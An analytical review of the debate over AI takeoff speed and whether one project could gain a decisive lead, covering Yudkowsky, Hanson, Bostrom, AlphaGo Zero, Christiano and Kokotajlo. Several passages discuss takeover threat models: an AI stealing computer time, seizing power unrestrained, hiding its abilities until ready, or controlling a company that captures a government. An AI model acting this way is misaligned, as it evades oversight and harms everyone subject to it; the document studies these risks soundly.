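Large language models fit neither man's expectations completely. They are general, as Yudkowsky expected. A single model can write code, translate and answer questions about law or chemistry without engineers building a separate part for each subject. But developers train these models on a large share of everything people have written, using enormous amounts of computing power, which is much closer to Hanson's view that an AI's ability would come mainly from accumulated content and hardware. One commenter on the review said the evidence already clearly favoured one side on two main points, though neither was literally settled. It favoured Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general AI designs, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

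Yudkowsky later went further, telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued against Hanson. Reality, he said, had turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He recalled having told Hanson that humans design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. The reviewer searched the volume for that argument and did not find it, though Yudkowsky did say there that an AI able to do a job such as biological research would also be able to learn many others. Yudkowsky attributed the computing power used to the researchers' limitations, not to a basic fact about computer science. That explanation may be true, but it is compatible with almost any amount of computing power, so the growth in spending can't count against it.

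Hanson's published reply concerned a different system, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Yudkowsky saw this as strong evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. That defence would not cover language models, which are not narrow, although they depend on human writing. They are a bigger problem for his support of Cyc, because a fairly simple learning method could extract much of common sense from ordinary text, without people typing it in one fact at a time.

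For the question of whether one project could pull ahead, what modern systems are built from matters more than whether Hanson or Yudkowsky predicted better. Much of the training text is public, and the transformer was described in an open paper, which makes it easier for rivals to follow. The need for computing power rules out a small team in a basement, because a project has to raise enough money to buy chips from other companies. That expense also reduces the number of projects that can compete. Hanson was right that no small team would build such a system from its own ideas, but the result is a race among a few very rich organisations rather than the broad economy of small specialists he had in mind.

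People also made nearly all of the improvements that the reviewer scored, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when an AI makes them. For that case, the debate had produced a threshold, k = 1, but no estimate of whether a real system would be above or below it. In 2013, Yudkowsky tried to work out what evidence could provide such an estimate.

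## 2013 to 2014: returns on reinvested intelligence, and how large a lead decides

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what an AI gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. It might get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which could help it find the next improvement. He called this gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He kept Fermi's k as a loose measure of it and described how the world might look at different values of k.

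If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose ability grows only with the logarithm of the work that goes into it. An AI that does 1,000 units of work on itself gains 3 units of ability (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000). If it reinvests those, 1,003 units of work yield 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve only a little more than one copy would.

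If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth until the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. No single AI matters much, because each does only a tiny part of the world's research. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, the first AI to reach that level improves enormously by rewriting its own software and by buying or stealing time on other people's computers.

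The reactor also shows why delays matter. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without them k was 0.9946, so the late neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow, and it doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI can change its code immediately, but it has to wait for a factory to make better chips. An AI that passes the threshold only with the help of new chips would improve at the pace of chip manufacturing, and its rivals might buy the same chips.

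### Chess, chips and science

Yudkowsky did not expect one law to cover every kind of investment, so he went through cases with very different returns.

In chess, each doubling of computing power lets a program look a roughly fixed distance further ahead, which adds a roughly fixed number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Whether these returns look steeply diminishing depends on the unit. They do in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Each doubling of computing power therefore multiplies those odds by a roughly fixed factor.

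Better algorithms also helped a great deal. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a computer with about a fifth of that power. But people wrote these improvements, and a chess program that plays better is no better at writing chess programs. Yudkowsky also noted that the algorithms improved especially fast once programmers began to publish their code, which is evidence of rapid progress shared among programmers.

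Chips come closer to a real loop, because engineers use computers to design them. Intel's research effort grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips doubled in less time than the effort did. Each doubling of effort therefore produced more than one doubling of computing power, which corresponds to r above 1. This probably overstates the returns, because universities and equipment makers also did some of the work.

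Yudkowsky then imagined researchers who run on the chips they design. If human researchers double chip speed in 18 months, researchers running twice as fast would need 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He did not believe this figure, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. The calculation is also based on a fixed workforce doubling chip speed in 18 months, although Intel's research effort kept growing. With r above 1, the researchers would still accelerate, but more slowly than he calculated, even before accounting for experiments and factories that faster thinking does not speed up.

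Science as a whole is the least encouraging case. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that in many fields exponentially more research was producing roughly constant progress. He blamed social factors that dilute the average contribution as a field grows, which a single AI might escape. But he also mentioned that later discoveries may be harder, which would slow an AI as well, and paper counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

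### What brain size can and can't show

Human evolution was central to Yudkowsky's case. He had argued in 2008 that evolution did not slow down on the way to humans, and in 2013 he added an argument about brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the spare energy should go elsewhere, such as to the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists know the same effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky presented this as a new way to read the fossil record, which he thought gave no direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size.

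The argument is weaker than it looks, because natural selection rewards surviving children rather than intelligence. Bigger brains might have become more valuable because early humans had to compete with increasingly clever neighbours, even if each gain in ability was harder to get than the last. Yudkowsky himself distinguished between returns in ability and returns in surviving children, and pointed out that von Neumann, for all his intelligence, had only one child. He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns in ability. Our own history may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it usually is, because planets where it is too hard to evolve have no one on them to notice.

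Yudkowsky makes his biggest leap when he applies this record to AI. Evolution improved brains from outside, by much the same method throughout, whereas the AI he describes improves itself. He concludes, as he did in 2008, that an AI will either stall or take off. But he accepts that the difficulty of improving a mind almost certainly differs between evolution, human engineers and AI. The record is evidence against a fizzle in which every step needs exponentially more hardware, since nothing of the kind happened to our ancestors. It gives little indication of whether k for an AI would be slightly above 1 or far above it.

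Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and state which past observations would refute it. Even a reliable curve would not settle whether a takeoff would be local. Bostrom approached that problem by asking how fast a takeoff would be.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, dates the start of a takeoff from the moment a machine matches an ordinary adult in general reasoning. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time for treaties and new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and based this on an equation:

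dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence. O is optimisation power, the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. R is recalcitrance, or how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom calls the equation qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities. Until then it can't be wrong, because some value of R will fit any rate of progress. The argument therefore depends on his claims about O and R near human level.

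Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low there. Programmers might lack only one key insight, so that the AI jumps past human level when they find it. An AI that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could read the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Enough hardware may also already exist to run many copies of the program. If the program fits on one PC, a project could run thousands of copies for a million dollars, though Bostrom admits that a program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to copy.

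One reader in *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of the chapter, objected that unused hardware and unread text are one-off gains, and that both were probably gone already. The objection has held up well for text, because large language models are already trained on the text that a finished system would otherwise have been the first to use.

### A worked crossover

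Optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, comes from the system itself, its project, and any work from the rest of the world that the project can use. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. After that, each improvement substantially increases the effort going into the next one.

In his example, outside effort is constant and the system doubles in ability every 18 months before the crossover. For this to happen, recalcitrance must fall in proportion as ability rises. If ability is 1 at the crossover and outside effort is also 1, total effort is 1 + I, and

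dI/dt = c(1 + I)I

where c = (ln 2)/18 per month. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and would become infinite at 18 months if it met no physical limit.

Most of that speed comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. The cases in the following table start at the same point and speed, and differ only in how hard the system is to improve as its ability grows.

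| Recalcitrance as ability grows | First doubling after the crossover | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Falls with the square root of ability | 8.8 months | 3.3 years |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | About 2,100 years |

In every row the system's own work speeds up its progress, as Bostrom says it should. But the rows range from a moderate takeoff to one slower than any he considers, and the top three would be hard to tell apart during the first doubling. He offers his example only as an illustration. He chose 18 months because it roughly matched past progress in hardware and software, but the people behind that progress increased their effort every year. If their effort doubled half as often as computing power did, recalcitrance fell only in inverse proportion to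 the square root of ability.

A project can pass the crossover without outpacing the world. Suppose a project gets 100 units of effort from its staff and the outside work it can use, and 101 from its own system. If everyone else puts 10,000 units into other AI systems, the project still accounts for only about 2% of the total.

### From the length of a takeoff to its locality

To work out whether a takeoff would be local, Bostrom compares how long it would last with how far the follower is behind the leader. If the takeoff is shorter than that gap, the leader completes it before the follower begins its own. He estimates typical gaps from six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

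| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
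| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

A takeoff that lasts a few days would be shorter than even the smallest of these gaps, so two projects would almost certainly not go through it at the same time. If it lasts decades, a five-year lead is not enough to keep others out. With a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

Bostrom then shows that the leading project can win even if a follower starts its takeoff before the leader finishes. Suppose a takeoff takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. When the leader finishes, the follower is halfway through its own takeoff and three months from the crossover. The lead should therefore be compared with the explosive final stretch, which may be much shorter than the whole takeoff. Five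 of the six historical gaps are longer than three months.

The dates depend on what counts as the same achievement, as Bostrom acknowledges. His table gives 1953 for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, the year of the first Soviet test to involve fusion. But he measures the gap to 1955, when fusion first produced most of a Soviet bomb's power. Ending the gap at the 1953 test would shorten it from 36 months to nine. The one-month gap in spaceflight ends with Alan Shepard's brief suborbital flight. The first American to orbit the Earth did so ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

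A more serious problem is that these were military or prestige projects of two hostile governments, each of which had to build its own plants and rockets. Companies that hire each other's engineers may follow one another much more closely. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be more like AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by the early 1970s. Academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. Secrecy preserved Britain's lead for several years but did not make Britain dominant.

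Technology has spread faster over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, whereas followers in Bostrom's six races were at most five years behind. He thinks AI could partly reverse this trend. A follower who falls far enough behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. An AI would also have no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe. But theft could quickly erase a lead, and Bostrom adds in an endnote that an AI might be especially easy to steal because it is software that fits on a portable drive.

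### The advantage America did not use

Bostrom still has to show that the winner would use its lead, and in his closest precedent the leading country did not. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and he thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. It could have threatened to destroy the industry of any country that tried to build its own bomb. Prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and von Neumann, favoured a first strike or the threat of one.

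The government tried a gentler approach, the Baruch plan of 1946. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly and placed nuclear technology under an international agency, with no veto for the great powers. Stalin refused because he expected the other members of the United Nations to outvote him.

Bostrom argues that several things that restrain people and governments might not restrain an AI. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much, because each additional piece of land is worth less to it than the last. An AI might value every additional unit of resources equally and take such a gamble. People also hesitate when they can't foresee the result, while a superintelligence might see it more clearly.

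Human conspirators must also worry about each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five. This gives everyone a reason to respect the existing rules, but an AI that acts as a single agent has no factions and so lacks that reason. Lastly, a nuclear war would have done appalling harm even to the winner. Disarming every other country without killing anyone would be much more tempting, though Bostrom calls the superiority this would take almost magical.

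These arguments are about an AI acting for itself. A company or government in control of one would still have many of the human reasons for restraint, and Bostrom concedes that such a group may also face the problem of factions. The claim that the winner could take over easily also assumes that it would be far ahead. In the nuclear case, his only detailed example of a country with a possibly decisive advantage, a four-year lead did not produce a world government.

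### Hanson's reply

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson complained on his blog that it barely addressed his objection from 2008. He still could not see how a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become better at innovating than everyone else combined.

Hanson's answer starts from his definition of intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds. People and computers do these tasks by combining many specialized modules, so a generally capable system probably needs thousands of good ones. There is no single place to improve them all. A team that improves one module usually sells the result, which pays for its next project and helps everyone else. He thought that improving thousands of modules at once was far beyond a project of the size that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets. He compared the idea to a blacksmith in the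 year 1000 forging "industry" by himself.

Hanson also argued that feedback by itself does not give any one project an advantage. If better software makes it easier to write more software, this should be nearly as true outside the project as inside it. A project that kept its work secret would also lose its income. As in 2008, he made an exception for emulated brains.

Bostrom's argument for a takeoff in days or weeks by a small project depends almost entirely on Hanson being wrong. The crossover example uses a single number, I, for both the system's capability and how much it can contribute to its own improvement. But if intelligence is an average over thousands of skills, that average could rise for years while the few skills the system lacks still delay its research. Bostrom's partial answer is that a system good enough at programming and AI design could build the other skills it needs.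 That works only if AI design does not itself depend on a very wide range of skills.

The generality of large language models has weakened Hanson's picture of separate modules. But several companies train such models at the same time with similar methods, so his objection about the rest of the world stands. Bostrom can answer it only if rivals cannot match or rent the leader's system at any point during the explosive phase.

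How much better that system must be depends on the leader's share of the world's research. Suppose a project does 5% of all AI research, and its AI multiplies its output while nobody else gains. The project overtakes the rest of the world combined only when its output grows more than 19-fold. If its rivals have a weaker AI that doubles their output, the project's output must grow more than 38-fold. These figures assume that the rivals pool what they learn, as Hanson expected. If they keep secrets from one another, the leader only has to outpace the strongest of them, which could take a much smaller gain.

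Hanson doubted that such a gain would arrive suddenly. To support his view that big insights are rare, he later argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that, judging by citation counts, no academic field advances mainly in large lumps. Citations are a poor measure of what an idea makes possible, but if AI improves in small steps, rivals have more chances to copy each step before the leader reaches the crossover.

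## 2016 to 2021: sudden jumps, gradual takeoff and the short decisive lead

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, was a difficult case for Hanson's view that AI advances in small steps, which rivals can copy one at a time. It put one laboratory well ahead of everyone else, at least in one game. AlphaGo defeated the European champion in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) says that most Go researchers outside DeepMind had not expected a champion-level program in the near term.

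### A program that taught itself Go

AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop. A neural network looks at a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and each game has a result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

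l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term with z penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The term with π penalises the network when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced, and the last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. The network learns to produce without searching what it previously needed a search to find, so the next round of games starts with a stronger player.

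In a three-day run the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

| Version | Learned from | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
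|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 176 graphics chips (GPUs) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The finished program needed the four chips to play. Training took far more hardware, with 64 GPUs adjusting the network and other machines playing the games. Silver and colleagues do not say how many machines played the games, so the total computing power used in training is unknown, as Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *ELF OpenGo*.

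### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published his response, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, in 2017. He argued that people had spent centuries accumulating knowledge of Go, and that AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of it. He took this as evidence against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, and added that AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need components from an economy of specialised companies. If nobody else could build it, he wrote, either they could not get Google's chips or DeepMind was unusually skilled at using published ideas.

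The speed of progress in Go impressed Yudkowsky most. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Hanson still doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that computer science already had simple, general tools that gave superhuman results, such as methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many simple tools, and the hard part is usually managing the resulting complexity. He saw little reason to think that whoever found the next tool, or even the last one, would rapidly outpace everyone else. He accepted that both views were hard to prove wrong.

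The ratings support Yudkowsky's claim about architecture more than his claim that human knowledge was worthless. The rating rose by 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which still learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, added 327. Silver and colleagues also tested parts of Zero's design separately. Using a residual network, which has shortcuts that let information skip layers, raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. But Microsoft researchers had published the residual design in 2015, so DeepMind had pulled ahead partly by using a competitor's open research, much as Hanson would have expected.

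AlphaGo Zero's loop is also narrower than the one in Yudkowsky's theory. The program got better at Go over forty days, but its training method didn't change. Go is unusually easy to practise, because a computer can play a game in minutes and the rules determine exactly who won. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that people had known the same rules and still needed centuries to learn to play well. That is a good argument about the speed of learning when practice is quick and easy, but it doesn't apply to work such as drug development, where even a very fast learner has to wait for the results of each trial.

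### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind published its method but kept its code and trained networks private. Tanksley and Wunsch report that attempts to reproduce the first AlphaGo had failed, largely because outsiders found it hard to obtain the hundreds of thousands of expert games used in training. AlphaGo Zero needed no such games, which Yudkowsky found striking and which also made the system easier to copy.

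Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, wrote Leela Zero, an open version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that training it on his own hardware would take 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to help. They began using their computers to generate the training games on 10 November 2017, 23 days after DeepMind's announcement. About 500 people connected on a typical day, according to *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*, published by the Chinese news outlet Shine.

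Facebook began its own attempt early in 2018 and released the result, ELF OpenGo, on 2 May, less than seven months after AlphaGo Zero. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reports that it beat Leela Zero, then the strongest public program, by 198 games to 2, and won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. The record against those players later reached 20 to 0. These results came from a prototype. For the final version, Facebook trained a new network from scratch on 2,000 GPUs, and it became superhuman after nine days.

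The computation needed to train a strong Go program then fell sharply. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that ELF OpenGo's training took about 74 GPU-years. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained a stronger program, KataGo, in 19 days on no more than 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. To find out what made training faster, he removed one group of changes at a time and measured how much longer training took. One change had the network predict who would end up owning each point on the board, so that after a loss it could learn where it had gone wrong. No single group made training more than 1.65 times as fast, but the six together made it about nine times as fast. Wu thought this was probably an underestimate and attributed part of the remaining gap with ELF OpenGo to differences in engineering. This looks like Hanson's kind of progress, in which many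 modest improvements add up, some from outside the leading laboratory.

In December 2017, DeepMind applied a more general version of its method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Volunteers copied this program too. Their version, Leela Chess Zero, beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup competition against the best conventional chess programs in February 2019.

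All of these projects worked from DeepMind's papers, so their dates show how fast a published method spreads. A secret method could take much longer. DeepMind had AlphaGo Master by January 2017, nine months before it explained the method, and nobody outside could have copied that method from the games alone. Extra strength at Go also matters little beyond a certain point, so DeepMind had little reason to protect its lead. A laboratory whose AI was improving the laboratory's own research would have a much stronger reason to protect its lead.

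### Jumps in other technologies

AlphaGo might have been an exception, so it helps to know how often technologies jump. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, published a study of past technologies that measured the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If a record had been rising by b units a year, and a new invention beat the level expected from that trend by J units, the jump was J/b years. For example, if the height of a region's tallest building had been rising by half a metre a year, and a new building stood 60 metres above the trend, the jump would be 120 years. AI Impacts counted a jump as large if it was more than 100 years.

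AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced large jumps. These included the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly that far. The first that could was much faster than any ship, so the record for crossing the ocean suddenly improved. AlexNet, the image-recognition program from 2012, was not among the ten.

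AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its ten events in 38 trends don't measure how common jumps are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this with a separate sample of technologies and got a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the chance for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, because nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics and he saw nothing comparable ahead for AI. He also pointed out that a jump just as AI reaches human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in its history.

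Even a very large jump may give nobody a lead. One of the ten jumps came in 1987, when physicists found a material that loses all electrical resistance at a far higher temperature than any known before. Laboratories around the world reproduced it within weeks, because the recipe was simple and the ingredients were easy to buy. The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted much longer, because a rival needed reactors and enrichment plants. A jump may also hardly matter. The German Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about six times as high as any earlier human-made object had gone, but it achieved little in the war. For one AI project to leap ahead of the world, its jump would have to be in an ability that brings power, and be as hard to repeat as nuclear weapons were.

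### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most influential argument that such a jump was unlikely. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people want it and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build and sell the worse version first. AI that can transform the economy should therefore come after AI that is merely very valuable, and the money made from the earlier AI will attract more investors and competitors. By the time anyone can make the next improvement, most of the easy gains will be gone.

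Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and he made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. As the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows by just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than anything in economic history, and the world would look very strange for several years before the fastest part began. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

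Christiano's test makes a clear prediction about speed, but it measures total world output, so it can't show where the growth happens. Suppose one country produces 10% of world output, and output stays constant everywhere else. If that country's output grows elevenfold in four years, world output doubles and the country's share rises to 55%. If world output doubles again the next year, its share reaches about 78%. This takeoff is gradual by Christiano's test, but it is also local. He expects many winners because investors compete, which is a separate claim from his view that progress will be smooth.

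### AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised molecular nanotechnology, questioned whether AI takeoff would involve a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he describes AI as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. AI research also consists of such jobs, including choosing a network design, writing code and running tests. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each piece of automation speeds up work on the next. This process ends with a service that develops new services on request. The whole collection could then do anything a superintelligence could do, even though no program in it had rewritten itself.

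Drexler's account has no seed AI, but a local takeoff could still happen. If every company can rent the service that develops new services, progress spreads as Hanson expected. But a company that owned the best such service could refuse to rent it out, and the self-improvement loop would then run inside that company, whether it consisted of one program or ten thousand. Large language models fit Drexler's description in how companies sell them, by the task and to anyone who pays, but less well in how they are built, since a single model does thousands of different jobs.

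### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of online conversations that began in September 2021, which MIRI later published. Yudkowsky accepted that AI progress might look smooth in hindsight, once people knew what to measure, but he thought its effects could still be sudden. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the growth rate is the same.

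Yudkowsky also doubted that a useful weaker version would always come first. He argued that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than enlarging the wings of one that nearly did. Christiano preferred examples such as ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily over decades. Each could find many supporting cases, and they could not agree on whether AlphaGo should have surprised someone with Christiano's views.

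They also disagreed about Yudkowsky's old comparison between apes and humans. Christiano conceded that it was awkward for his view, but replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so large, easy improvements were still available. He argued that AI companies constantly try to make their systems useful and should already have found such improvements. Yudkowsky agreed that this would make a difference, but he didn't think it showed that AI would become general by small steps.

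The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky most relevant to local takeoff was over whether one project could find an important idea that the others had missed. Christiano expected good ideas to take a lot of work, and larger rewards to attract more people to that work. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that everybody could see the route to advanced AI and knew how profitable it would be. He believed that companies and governments regularly overlook important opportunities. The Wright brothers fit his view, though few people were working on powered flight and the immediate profits were small. By 2021 neither was true of AI. Heavy investment makes it less likely that an idea goes unnoticed for years, but a project may need to keep it secret for only a few months.

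Christiano applied his general argument to recursive self-improvement too. He expected research to speed up gradually because AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky repeated his 2008 objection that much faster minds might break the economic patterns of the past. He also argued that the output test could fail even if Christiano was right about the technology, because the four-year doubling might never show up in the statistics. Regulators might keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, or an AI that planned to seize power might hide its abilities until it was ready.

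Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI systems had reached it. The result favours Yudkowsky on speed, but only slightly, because neither man had thought it likely. It also gave little support to local takeoff, because the two companies' systems solved the same five of the six problems and the companies announced their results within days of each other.

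Language models had meanwhile partly changed Yudkowsky's view. He now thought AI might pass human level in some respects before any foom began, and might stay there for a while.

### A lead of a few months

Earlier debate had mostly treated gradual takeoff and shared takeoff as the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, separated them in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's remark that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

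His evidence included a thought experiment in which countries have Elo ratings for war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would rate about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. He also noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that their replacements soon became obsolete too. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If everything happens 10 times faster, a three-year lead gives the same advantage. At 100 times faster, the lead needed is less than four months, which technology companies often have.

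Kokotajlo also responded to Hanson's objection that no project could out-invent everybody else. He argued that a project can use every idea that others publish and add its own secret ones, so it can stay ahead while producing only a small part of the world's research. He thought no country had managed this in the Industrial Revolution because spies and emigrants had decades to carry ideas out of an entire economy. An AI company would have to protect the secrets of one organisation for a few years at most.

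The comparison with 1939 leaves out equipment. Germany's advantage over the world of 1910 would have come from having thousands of aircraft and tanks as well as from knowing how to build them. A laboratory with 30 years' worth of extra ideas would have only the knowledge, so it would first have to turn those ideas into equipment or find a way to win without it.

Commenters disputed the claim that a lead could last. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he did not think it plausible for something as small as a company. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, taking over a government by lobbying and political campaigning rather than by force.

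In January 2021 Kokotajlo reviewed his own post and withdrew its central argument. He had found a mistake that, as far as he could tell, no commenter had noticed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has H ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains g ideas a year, the lead in years is

L = H/g

Suppose the leader has 300 private ideas and the follower gains 100 a year, so the lead is three years. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader needs 3,000 private ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as extending a lead from three years to thirty would have been in the twentieth century.

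He compared the two projects to cars speeding up on the slip road to a motorway. If each car relies on its own engine, the gap in metres grows but the gap in seconds stays the same. Likewise, if every project keeps its ideas to itself, a constant lead in time becomes an ever larger lead in capability. Public research acts like a wind that blows equally on both cars. If most of the push comes from that wind, the gap in seconds shrinks quickly.

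### What a gradual, local takeoff needs

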